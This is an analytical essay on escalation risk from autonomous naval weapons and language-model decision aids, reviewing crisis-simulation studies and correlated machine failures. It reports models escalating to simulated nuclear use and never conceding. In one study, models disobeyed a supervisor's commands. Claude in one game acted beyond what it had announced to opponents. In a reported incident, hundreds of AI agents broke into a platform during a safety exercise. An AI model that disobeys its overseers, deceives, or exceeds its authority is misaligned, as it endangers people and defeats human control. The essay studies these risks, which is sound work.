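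| Permission lasts | Aim changes first, ordinary week (q = 1%) | Aim changes first, during talks (q = 10%) | Hours in which the battery is safe from attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 2% | 19% | 22 |
| 6 hours | 6% | 47% | 18 |
| 24 hours | 21% | 92% | 0 |

The chance of a wrongful strike is lower than these figures, because the battery would also have to do something that triggers the permission. The figures still show that the time limit should depend more on diplomacy than on the boats. Six hours looks tolerable in an ordinary week but reckless during talks. Because the boats will not receive news of talks that begin after the link fails, the commander has to set the limit for the fastest political change he thinks likely.

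Suppose the government has authorised the boats to destroy a mainland battery if it fires on them first. The authorisation covers one marked stretch of coast and lasts for two hours after the last message the boats authenticated. The link fails at noon.

In the first stage of the case, the government's aim in the war is still to keep the strait open. The battery's radar tracks the boats from half past twelve, but the battery does not fire, so the boats have no permission to strike, and they move out of range. If the battery launches at half past one, the boats are permitted to destroy it, and the government is responsible for the escalation risk because it accepted that risk in the morning. If the battery launches at three, the permission has gone, and the boats can only shoot at the incoming missiles and run. Some boats may be lost, and the enemy may close the strait after only two hours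 of jamming.

In the second stage, at one o'clock, the government decides to settle for a ceasefire line. The boats keep the permission they were given for the old aim for another hour, so a launch at half past one would bring a strike that the government no longer wants. At two o'clock the permission lapses, and the boats can no longer strike the mainland. The time limit confines the error to an hour without any judgement by the software.

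The boats could still wreck the ceasefire by attacking at sea, so their authority to do that has to lapse too, but more slowly. They might stop attacking enemy vessels at midnight, except to return fire, and leave the strait at noon the next day. If the aim turns out to be unchanged, each step gives up more of the original mission.

Even if the link holds, an officer ashore who has to renew the permission every two hours will soon do it by reflex, and the time limit will become a formality. Each renewal should therefore require him to state the government's aim that day, so that he has to find out what it is. An area limit also depends on the boats having an accurate position, and an enemy can falsify satellite navigation signals. A boat that cannot confirm its position should act as if it is outside the permitted area, though this gives the enemy another way to disarm it.

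A fixed schedule does let the government tell the enemy when the boats will stop, which a captain's discretion would not. Negotiators have long allowed for slow news. The armistice of 11 November 1918 was signed soon after five in the morning but took effect at eleven, partly so that word could reach the front. The government in the strait could offer a ceasefire ashore from two o'clock and at sea from noon the next day, and explain that ten boats cannot receive the order before then. But if the talks then failed, the enemy would know when the strait would be undefended.

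## How language models behave in simulated crises

If permissions expire on a schedule, the boats in the strait don't have to judge whether their orders still fit. But this doesn't help an officer at headquarters whose decision-support system runs on a language model and recommends a strike on the radar battery. Since 2024, researchers have published experiments on how language models behave in simulated international crises. In most of these experiments, the models either lead fictional countries or choose from a list of possible responses.

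These experiments can measure a model's readiness to escalate and its readiness to concede. Readiness to escalate is how often, and how far, the model chooses a step that widens or intensifies the conflict. Readiness to concede is how often it gives something up, withdraws or settles for a smaller aim. A model can be low on both if it holds its position for weeks without attacking or offering anything. Most of the studies measure only readiness to escalate, which bears on the doctrine about accepting risk. Readiness to concede bears on the doctrine about keeping or changing the objective.

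### The experiments of 2024

The best-known early study is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024). In each simulation, a single model played all eight countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions ranging from peace negotiations to nuclear attack, and a language model then described the state of the world for the next day. Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, in scenarios that opened neutrally, with an invasion or with a cyberattack. They ran each combination ten times and scored every action from −2 for steps such as disarmament to 60 for nuclear escalation.

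Elbaum and Panter (2025) later reused this design in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, where they summarise the earlier findings. All five models escalated at first, none de-escalated during a simulation, and the jumps followed no predictable pattern. GPT-4-Base escalated the most. It was the only model not trained on human feedback, a process in which people rate a model's answers and developers reward the kind those people prefer. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, and violent or nuclear actions were rare. They also describe a 2025 study of 12 newer models, in which models disobeyed a supervisor's commands and launched simulated nuclear strikes.

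The scoring combines readiness to attack with readiness to make concessions. A country would need 30 peace offers to cancel out one nuclear attack. That is a sensible way to rate danger, but a lower score could mean fewer attacks, more concessions or both.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts play in teams through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had language models simulate the teams. The models and the experts agreed on a good deal, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario significantly affected the models' choices. Whether the researchers described the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. A pacifist on a real staff would argue with more aggressive colleagues, so a commander who replaced advisers with a model would lose much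 of the disagreement that makes advisers useful. The game offered no nuclear options, which limits any comparison with later experiments.

### Payne's nuclear crises

In the most detailed recent experiment, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against one another. In each game, two players led nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

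On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne ranked them on a numerical ladder but showed the models only the descriptions.

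In 95 per cent of the games at least one side reached the level labelled "tactical nuclear use", and in 76 per cent at least one side reached nuclear threats against major cities. The 95 per cent figure may overstate how often anyone fired a nuclear weapon, because the ladder ranks a threat against cities above a limited nuclear strike. A side that went straight to the threat would also count as having reached the lower level.

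The figures also include accidents. Each time a model chose an action at the nuclear levels, the simulation had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one up to three rungs higher, and only the side that suffered the accident would know about it. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, and Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose actions already near the top of the ladder, a final warning in one and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other, and accidents raised them to all-out war.

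GPT-5.2 escalated and won more often when a game had a deadline. In open-ended games it lost all four matches against other models, and it reached the tactical nuclear level in 17 per cent of its games. With a deadline it won six of eight and reached that level every time. On the last turn of one game, it reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat".

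Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. In the prompts for two of the four deadline scenarios, defeat meant annihilation or the end of the regime, which could also explain escalation. But GPT-5.2 also used nuclear weapons in a race for mineral deposits, where the loser would suffer economically but survive. The deadline is therefore a more likely explanation than the stakes alone.

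The result suggests a risk in permissions that expire. If the boats' software were given the goal of an open strait and told that its permission to strike would expire at two o'clock, it too would have a deadline. The permission in the strait case is fairly safe because it applies only after the battery has fired. A looser permission, which let the software judge whether the battery was a threat, might lead to a strike just before two because the permission was about to expire.

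The models competed in risk-taking much as Schelling described, but their threats seldom worked. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions. Claude's announcements matched its actions 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation, but at the nuclear levels it usually went further than it had announced. Claude was deceiving an opponent in these cases, and the experiment did not test whether a model would mislead its own commander.

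Different models could also respond to the same crisis with very different levels of escalation. In a scenario about the credibility of an alliance, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities in a 16-turn game. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns, and neither went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, although one was slowly losing territory throughout. Even if a government chose between these models on price, its choice would also affect how its AI adviser behaved in a crisis.

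### Why no model conceded

The models playing the two sides made about 650 choices and never picked any of the eight options below the status quo, which ranged from a symbolic gesture of restraint to surrender. Their mildest choice, made 45 times, was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions. When they de-escalated, they used less violence but gave nothing up. Payne calls this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming".

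This would be a serious defect under the doctrine on objectives. Clausewitz expected a government to give up an aim once the remaining effort exceeded its value, as Washington eventually did in Korea. An adviser that behaved like these models could recommend jamming the radar battery instead of bombing it, but would not recommend settling for a ceasefire line, however badly the fighting in the strait was going.

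But the rules gave the models little reason to concede. On each turn, the side that chose the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices. Suppose that a gap of 100 points moved one unit of territory (an invented rate), and that the opponent chose large-scale exercises, which score 40 on the ladder. A model would lose 0.4 units by returning to the start line, at 0, and 0.55 units by proposing a ceasefire, at −15. It gained nothing in return for the proposal, because the rules didn't let the two sides end the game by agreeing to a ceasefire. A game ended when one side gained five units or surrendered, when both launched all-out nuclear war, or when the turns ran out.

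The instructions also discouraged conceding. According to the prompts, backing down in the alliance scenario would make three allies reconsider their security commitments, and failing to act pre-emptively in the first-strike scenario meant certain destruction. A human player who took these instructions seriously might not have conceded either.

The rules do not fully explain the models' choices, however. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 often chose restrained moves while it was losing, even though this meant giving up territory. Yet it never tried the smallest concession available, which would have lost it only slightly more. This suggests that it avoided concessions more than the scoring required, and Payne wonders whether the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

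Payne treats a return to the start line as the status quo rather than a concession, but a side that advances and then sends its forces home has withdrawn in the ordinary sense. Some of the 45 cases may have been withdrawals of this kind. None of the games could show a model changing its aim, because the scenarios fixed the aim and the score measured progress towards it.

### Single questions without an opponent

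Models look far more cautious when researchers ask them for only one recommendation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios. The researchers work at CSIS and at Scale AI, which sells planning software to armed forces. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The researchers varied which country the model advised and whether the prompt mentioned a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike. They asked every question five times with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers across all 151 scenarios.

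The share of escalation answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Nuclear use made up less than 2 per cent of each model's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose no escalation more often than any other model, at 58 per cent, but it also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9 per cent.

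The country a model advised affected its answers more than the added sentences did. Averaged across models, 31 per cent of answers were nuclear when the models advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. The added sentences raised the share of nuclear answers by at most 8 percentage points. Some of the difference between countries may be justified, because Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In an earlier benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, which Elbaum and Panter describe, models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. That benchmark tested other models and covered intervention and alliances as well as escalation, so both results may be right.

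The answers were also unstable. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent of the prompts, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others; DeepSeek did so for 42 per cent. An officer who asks only once would not see this variation.

Asking a model an identical question repeatedly understates how inconsistent its answers would be in practice, because two officers rarely phrase a question the same way. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava and Hullman (2024) let models answer in their own words and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. For most of the models they studied, rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could produce more inconsistency than the model's built-in randomness. A military staff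 could reduce that randomness with a software setting, but it would still have to choose between equally good wordings that can produce different answers.

The least forceful option on the benchmark's escalation menu is "no escalation", so the menu doesn't measure willingness to concede. The arms control questions, where models judge whether a state should cooperate with an agreement that limits nuclear weapons or their spread, come a little closer. GLM recommended against cooperating 72 per cent of the time and Gemini 69 per cent. Claude, one of the least forceful models in a crisis, did so more often than five of the other seven models, so restraint in a crisis evidently doesn't predict whether a model will recommend accepting a limit.

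Even these refusals partly reflect the answer choices, which were limited to cooperating or not cooperating. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers. All 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions, as a diplomat probably would have.

In an earlier study, *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) gave five models three options with the same expected value: a certain half point, a 50 per cent chance of one point, and a 25 per cent chance of two points. In the geopolitical scenarios, he called these negotiate, match and escalate. Half the prompts described the situation as an opportunity to gain something and half as a threatened loss.

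The models chose to escalate in 1 of 720 valid decisions across the three English-language scenarios. When one scenario, a border dispute, was translated into French, they chose to escalate in 12 of 245 decisions, or about 5 per cent. That rate is still low, but it is a large change for a translation to make.

Describing a situation as a loss had a much bigger effect on the middle option, matching the adversary's move. In the English border dispute, the models chose it in 32 per cent of cases when they stood to gain and in 75 per cent when they stood to lose. People show the same tendency, which prospect theory describes. The effect disappeared when Payne removed the story and left only the mathematics, and in a dispute over a trade route it was small and reversed.

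For a government deciding whether to keep pursuing its aim, this matters more than the single choice to escalate. Staff papers written after a bad week will describe losses, and a model that reads them may recommend matching the enemy because of those losses, when the decision should depend on the effort still required. The study does not measure concession, though, because its negotiating option guaranteed a benefit and required giving nothing up.

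### Lawful targets and wider wars

Models may also widen a war through the targets they choose. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulations of an air conflict between six invented countries, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Each simulation lasted 14 turns, and on each turn a country chose three actions from a list of 30. Five of the 30 were strikes on civilian targets, such as a hospital or refugee camp, and five were on targets with both civilian and military uses, such as a railway station.

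Llama struck at least one civilian target in 67 per cent of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini in 17 per cent. To estimate the harm, Drinkall assigned each kind of strike on a civilian or dual-use target the average number of civilian deaths in three historical cases. The average estimate rose from 16.5 deaths per strike in the first four turns of a simulation to 27.7 in the last five. He says these estimates are rough, and they are better for comparing models than for predicting casualties.

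The pattern matters for escalation because belligerents often keep a war limited by sparing certain kinds of target, and these models spared less as the fighting continued. But a legal benchmark can't replace an escalation benchmark, because a strike on the mainland radar battery would count as an attack on a military target and add nothing to any of Drinkall's four measures, even if it started a general war. The list also contained diplomatic and de-escalatory actions, but Drinkall left them out of the analysis, so the study doesn't measure the models' readiness to concede.

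### Why the results differ

The experiments range from almost no escalation to nuclear crises in nearly every game.

| Study | Form of the test | Readiness to escalate | Readiness to concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues, 2024 | Eight countries, 14 days | All models escalated; nuclear attacks were rare | On the menu, but combined with escalation in one score |
| Payne, 2025 | One question | Riskiest option once in 720 decisions in English | Negotiation on offer, but at no cost |
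| Drinkall, 2025 | Six countries, 14 turns | Civilian targets struck in 17 to 67% of runs | On the menu, but not analysed |
| Payne, 2026 | Two countries, up to 40 turns | Tactical nuclear level or higher in 95% of games | On the menu, never chosen |
| Jensen and colleagues, 2026 | One question | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers, threats in 8 to 22% | Not on the escalation menu |

Both of Payne's studies tested Claude Sonnet 4. The models in the 2025 study almost never escalated, but in the 2026 study Claude escalated to threats against cities in 64 per cent of its games. Since the model was the same, the difference must come from how the studies tested it.

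Part of the difference between the benchmark's rates and those in Payne's 2026 study arises because the benchmark counts answers, whereas the study counts games, each containing many choices. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 32 choices per game. If each choice carried a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, and the choices were independent, the chance of at least one use in a game would be 1 − 0.98^32, or about 48 per cent. If each carried an 8 per cent chance of nuclear threat or use, the chance of at least one in a game would be 1 − 0.92^32, or about 93 per cent.

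Models that seem cautious in single answers could therefore produce nuclear threats in nearly every long crisis without becoming more aggressive. Choices within a crisis are also not independent, because one side's threat makes another more likely. That, together with the scoring and the prompts, probably explains much of the remaining gap between 48 and 95 per cent. For the officer at headquarters, who may consult the software dozens of times a day, the rate per crisis matters more than the rate per answer.

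The two studies' stated goals differed too. Escalation brought no average advantage in Payne's 2025 study, but in the 2026 study it gained territory on every turn when the opponent escalated less. The models may simply have played each game sensibly. If so, a real system's behaviour will depend heavily on how its staff define success, as it did when the staff scored options by the chance of keeping the strait open.

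Giving a model a menu of options makes some actions easier to consider. A third of the options on Payne's escalation ladder were nuclear, and Drinkall's list of targets included a hospital alongside an airbase. No competent staff would offer a commander that hospital as a target. A researcher has good reason to include it, to test whether a model will avoid it, but the result is then a failure rate on a test that deliberately includes an unacceptable option.

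The effect of a model's generation is the hardest to isolate, because researchers have usually changed the test at the same time as the models. The behaviour of GPT-4-Base suggested that training matters, but it remains unknown whether newer models are more or less likely to escalate than those of 2024. Models from the same year differ enough to hide a modest trend.

### What users can change

Elbaum and Panter of the Council on Foreign Relations reply that the alarm is premature. They argue that governments will use language models anyway and that an ordinary user can make them much less escalatory at no cost. To test the second claim, they repeated the neutral scenario from Rivera and colleagues with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model with little safety training. They expected it to escalate readily, which would make it a hard test.

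The researchers tried two kinds of change, running each version ten times. One was to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The other was to add about 50 words or fewer to a prompt of about 1,800 words. Each addition was either a summary of research on escalation, an instruction to plan for unintended reactions, or an instruction to think about de-escalation before acting.

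| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to plan for unintended reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

These effects are large for so little work, and they weaken any claim that escalation is a fixed trait of language models. Telling the model what to aim for worked much better than telling it, through a summary of research, that adversaries might misread its actions. The summary barely helped, although an officer needs that knowledge to judge escalation risk.

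Lowering the temperature is a less dependable way to reduce escalation than the table suggests. It makes a model's most likely answer even more likely, which reduces escalation if that answer is mild and the dangerous ones are rare, as was apparently the case here. If the most likely answer were a strike on the mainland, a low temperature would make the model recommend it almost every time. Jensen and colleagues ran every model in their earlier benchmark at a temperature of zero, and some still escalated far more than others.

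The changes did not stop escalation altogether. On the last day, the average score was 11.1 without any change and 6.5 with the instruction to consider de-escalation. Nuclear actions fell from about six across ten runs with eight countries (an average of 0.08 per country per run) to none. But ten runs is a small sample. Even if a quarter of simulations with that instruction included a nuclear attack, there would be about a 1 in 18 chance of seeing none in ten.

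Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that they tested only one model and could not measure whether the countries achieved their objectives. A model that gave away the strait on the first day could therefore earn an excellent score. De-escalatory actions became more frequent, which is some evidence that users can make a model more willing to seek peace. But the scenario began without a war, so the countries did not have to give up anything they had been fighting for.

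An instruction to favour de-escalation also changes how much risk the government will run. Richard and Peters would object that an aggressor could exploit an adviser that consistently prefers restraint. The objection is fair if a junior analyst adds the instruction to a prompt and nobody else knows. It is much weaker if the risk owner approves the wording, knows how it affects the recommendations, and reviews it when the government changes its aim.

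### Advisers, weapons and human leaders

In most of these simulations a language model led a country, but armed forces that buy such models mainly want them to summarise intelligence, draft plans and suggest courses of action. Drinkall describes Thunderforge, a Pentagon project with Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft, which is meant to draft operational plans and test them in automated wargames under human oversight. A fielded version would have its own instructions, classified documents and tools, any of which could make its behaviour better or worse. Jensen and colleagues therefore want independent tests of each system in the form people will use. Neither their results nor anyone else's can replace such tests, because a simulation can show that a failure is possible but not how often it would occur in a particular headquarters.

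Most fielded weapons with autonomous functions do not use language models. A Patriot battery or a Harpy does not choose between threats and concessions, so prompts and deadlines cannot make it more or less cautious. The risk that such a weapon will widen a war depends on its targets, its sensors and the limits its commander sets. Experiments on language models therefore apply to the boats in the strait only if a language model controls them. They apply more directly to the officer with the ranked list.

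It is also unclear how the models compare with people in the same position. Human players escalate in wargames too, as the examples from Richard and Peters and from CNAS showed. Lamparth and colleagues had experts and models play the same crisis, but without nuclear options. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers. Payne compares his models with the historical record, in which no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, but adds that 80 years may be too short, and the crises too few, to show how strong human restraint is.

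Real leaders, however, have made concessions under nuclear pressure. When Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his missiles from Cuba, Kennedy promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Each conceded because he got something in return, and the rules of Payne's simulation did not allow the models to make such a trade.

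## Many machines, machine speed and the adversary's reading of them

Kennedy and Khrushchev reached their bargain six days after Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba, and in that time submarine and air-defence crews nearly escalated the crisis beyond their control. A government with hundreds of autonomous boats at sea would have far more encounters to worry about, some lasting only seconds. Its enemy would also be trying to work out whether any person had intended what the boats did.

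### One rule on many boats

Suppose the navy in the strait case has fifty groups of ten boats along a coast, each group under its own local commander. During the war, each boat has one encounter in which it might fire at the wrong thing, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so. (These figures are invented.) If the errors are independent, so that one boat's mistake makes another's no more likely, the chance of at least one wrongful shot in 500 encounters is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39 per cent. The expected number of wrongful shots is 500 × 0.001 = 0.5.

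Now suppose the boats make no individual errors, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that their shared software has a fault that makes all 500 fire. The expected number of wrongful shots is 0.001 × 500, which is again 0.5.

| | Independent errors | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wrongful shots | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of at least one | 39% | 0.1% |
| Chance of five or more | 0.02% | 0.1% |
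| Wrongful shots if anything goes wrong | Usually one, occasionally two or three | 500 |

A staff that reports only the expected number would give its superiors the same figure for an occasional mistake and for an unplanned offensive along an entire coast.

If errors are independent, a local commander with ten boats faces about a 1 per cent chance of a wrongful shot, and may well have the authority to accept that risk. But if all fifty commanders accept it, the fleet has a 39 per cent chance of at least one wrongful shot, a risk none of them has assessed. Someone above them has to calculate the combined risk and take responsibility for it.

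A local commander's authority to accept the risk of an occasional mistake does not extend to the risk of a software fault shared by all 500 boats. If that fault makes his ten boats fire, the other 490 will fire too, in waters he does not command. He probably did not choose the software, and he cannot know what the other groups will encounter. An enemy hit in 500 places would probably conclude that a general war had begun, and only the government may take that risk. Under the American risk manual's approach, the shared fault needs its own entry and a much more senior owner, however low its probability.

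A shared fault can be less likely to start a war than independent errors. Suppose one wrongful shot has a 1 per cent chance of starting a general war, and 500 have a 90 per cent chance. Independent errors produce 0.5 wrongful shots on average, so they carry a risk of war of about 0.5 × 1 per cent, or 0.5 per cent. The shared fault has a 0.1 per cent chance of producing all 500, so its risk is 0.1 per cent × 90 per cent, or 0.09 per cent. In this example, the shared fault is the greater danger only if a single wrongful shot has less than about a 0.2 per cent chance of starting a war.

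Countries sometimes forgive a single mistake. On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan, killing nobody. Two days later India blamed a technical malfunction, and that summer it dismissed three air force officers. Pakistan protested but did not fire back. It would have found the same explanation much harder to believe if fifty missiles had arrived in an hour.

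Shared faults are plausible because copies of a model tend to fail in the same conditions. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an autonomous border patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. If one boat in the strait would make that mistake, the other boats with the same software probably would too.

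Human captains also share errors because they attend the same schools and read the same doctrine, but they differ from one another far more than copies of a program do.

In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, according to a Reuters account cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The incident involved no weapons, but a forecast that treated each agent's misconduct as independent and unlikely would have badly underestimated the chance that hundreds would join in.

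A navy could reduce the danger by installing updates on a few boats at a time, or by using software from two suppliers, although two models trained on similar data may have similar faults. It could also adopt a stop rule, under which the first unexplained shot suspends permission to fire across the fleet until a person investigates. If the 500 encounters were spread over several weeks, the rule might limit the damage from a shared fault to a shot or two. But it needs a working communications link, and an enemy that learned of the rule could disarm the fleet by tricking one boat into firing. The rule also would not help if the enemy switched on all its coastal radars on the same morning and every boat reacted at once.

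### When two automated forces meet

The enemy may also have automated boats, in which case each side's rule affects how the other side's boats act. Let *a* be the number of shots the strait boats fire on average for each shot they receive, and *b* the same number for the enemy's boats. Each full exchange, out and back, multiplies the number of shots by *a* × *b*. If the product is below 1, an accidental shot leads to a few more and the firing dies out. If it is above 1, the firing grows until boats or ammunition run out.

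If *a* is 1.25 and *b* is 0.7, the product is 0.875 and the firing dies out. If the enemy then makes its boats a little more aggressive, so that *b* is 1, the product rises to 1.25, even though the strait boats' software hasn't changed. After ten exchanges, which take one minute at six seconds each, a single stray shot has turned into about nine.

Neither navy can work out the product, because each knows only its own number. Tests against a simulated enemy help only if the real enemy's software resembles the simulation. A government can protect itself by keeping its own number very low. For example, it can let the boats shoot down incoming missiles but require a person to approve any shot at whoever launched them. With that requirement, the government may lose boats to a second salvo that a faster reply would have prevented.

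Writers on this danger call the result a "flash war", which CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists among the risks people expect from military AI. The name recalls the stock market's flash crash of 6 May 2010. That afternoon an investment firm began selling about $4.1 billion of futures contracts on American shares, using a program that set its pace by trading volume and ignored price. Automated traders bought some of the contracts and passed them rapidly among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The Dow Jones index fell about 600 points in five minutes and regained most of the loss in the next twenty.

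The fall in the futures market ended after the exchange's computers automatically halted trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover when trading resumed. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the same delay before an autonomous weapon attacks. Five seconds was enough in Chicago because the exchange could stop every buyer and seller at once, and trading could resume without political deliberation. Nobody can halt two hostile navies at once, and a navy that pauses alone may come under fire.

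The analogy has other limits. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, but no one can undo the sinking of a ship. Other differences make the war at sea look safer. Many automated traders switched themselves off when prices stopped making sense, which deepened the crash by removing buyers. Boats that stopped firing when events stopped making sense would slow the fighting. Traders also make millions of deals a day, whereas two navies in a limited war may go days without firing a shot.

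The comparison became more worrying in 2015, when American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year, though economists still argue over how much his orders mattered. A third country that wanted two rivals to fight might likewise feed false signals to their automated forces.

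### RAND's game with thinking machines

Direct evidence on automated forces in a crisis is scarce. Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND ran a wargame with AI and autonomous systems on both sides for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), which they call an exploratory report. The speed of the autonomous systems did lead to inadvertent escalation. It was a single game, however, so it can show how such a thing might happen but gives no idea how often. People also had to represent the machines, and their beliefs about how machines behave will have shaped the outcome. Language models have since played both sides in games of their own, most recently a border crisis between two nuclear powers described by League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*

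To show resolve, the RAND players also changed how much autonomy their systems had. A government that lets its boats fire without human approval makes a clash more likely, much like Schelling's climber stepping closer to the edge. The other climber can see that step, but an adversary watching the boats can't see their settings, and a government could announce full autonomy while secretly keeping an officer in control. A wargame umpire can tell the other team what has changed, so games may make this kind of signal seem more useful than it is.

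Two of the findings seem to conflict. Crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, but other countries may not see replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones as a weaker commitment. Crews can deter because killing them risks a response from their government. During the Cold War, the few thousand American soldiers in West Berlin could not have defended the city, but the Soviet Union could not have taken it without killing them, and Washington could hardly have ignored their deaths. An attack on uncrewed boats carries less of that risk. The second finding may be true because allies also judge a commitment by bases, treaties and money. In that case, replacing crews could make a government's boats more tempting targets without reducing its allies' confidence.

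Wong and colleagues expect machines to be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signs that the other side wants to de-escalate. For example, an enemy might pull its patrol craft back ten miles to show that it wants talks. An officer who had followed the news might understand this, but autonomous boats would record only that the craft had moved, and might advance into the gap.

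### Resolve, restraint and machine error

The enemy will have the same difficulty with the boats. Accepting a risk works as a signal only if the other side reads resolve or restraint in it. According to a Just Security article on AI and intentions, the main question for Kennedy in 1962 was how far the Soviet Union was willing to go. An enemy watching the strait would ask the same about the boats' government. If the boats hold fire for an hour while the radar battery tracks them, their government may regard this as restraint, but the enemy might think the boats had lost their link or the software had failed to recognise the radar. The article also points out that people tend to see intention where there is none, so the enemy may find a message in a manoeuvre that nobody chose.

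Researchers have mostly tested reactions to drones. In 2016, CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* asked experts and members of the public about whether to send an aircraft into a disputed area, shoot one down, or escalate after losing one, and compared their answers for drones and crewed aircraft. These decisions are worth separating because the lack of a crew could make a country readier to send an aircraft or shoot one down, but slower to escalate after losing one.

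The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg found something similar in wargames where teams of military officers played through the same crisis, some with drones and others with crewed aircraft. He also ran survey experiments with officers and the public. People were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft, but teams that lost a drone to enemy fire responded less forcefully than teams that lost a crewed aircraft. He calls this "remote-controlled restraint". It probably stems from the absence of casualties. Mazarr and colleagues also list casualties on the rival's side among the factors that raise the risk of escalation.

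President Trump soon faced a similar choice, when Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz on 20 June 2019. He prepared to strike Iranian targets, then called off the attack. He said a general had told him that about 150 people might die, which he thought out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. He also said that a pilot aboard would have made a big difference. Trump had other reasons to avoid a war with Iran, but he gave the reason that Lin-Greenberg's results would predict.

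The overall risk of escalation can rise even when the risk per incident falls. Suppose a navy sends crewed ships on ten dangerous patrols a year, each with a 2 per cent chance of widening the conflict (these figures are invented). The chance that at least one patrol does so is 1 − 0.98^10, or 18 per cent. If the navy switches to uncrewed boats, the risk per patrol might fall to 0.5 per cent. But if it sends 60 patrols because no sailors are in danger, the yearly risk is 1 − 0.995^60, or 26 per cent.

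In Lin-Greenberg's games the machine was the target, and people may react quite differently when a machine does the shooting. The Just Security article describes research in which national security experts were less inclined to escalate after a human error, such as an accidental shootdown, than after an error by an AI-directed system. Those who favoured retaliation apparently wanted to "punish the rival for delegating lethal decision-making to a machine". The article gives neither the number of experts nor the size of the difference, so it only suggests that machine errors anger people more. This seems psychologically plausible, since people can sympathise with a frightened gunner who makes a mistake, but a government has plenty of time to think before it arms a machine.

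Together, the two lines of research suggest that holding fire and risking the boats is a better choice than it would be if the boats had crews. If the enemy sinks one of the ten boats, the boats' own government will probably find the loss fairly easy to bear. If a boat hits the radar battery and kills its crew, the enemy has reason to react strongly both to the deaths and to the fact that a machine caused them.

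Researchers tell participants in such experiments whether a person or a machine was responsible. The enemy in the strait would have to guess, or rely on the word of a government with good reason to lie. If governments learn that rivals forgive human errors more readily than machine errors, they will tend to blame an officer, and rivals will learn to doubt them. Most of the participants were also probably American, so the results are only weak evidence of how a government in Beijing or Moscow would respond.

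### Delegation as a threat

Some strategists see an advantage in a machine that nobody can call back. An article in War on the Rocks argues that an automated nuclear weapons system would make nuclear threats more believable. A leader might not carry out such a threat because of the consequences, but a computer would, unless someone had programmed it to consider them. Handing over the launch decision therefore commits the leader in advance. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* makes a milder claim about conventional weapons. It argues that autonomous systems make threats more credible because they can project force cheaply and without a large mobilisation, but that they also open new paths to unintended escalation.

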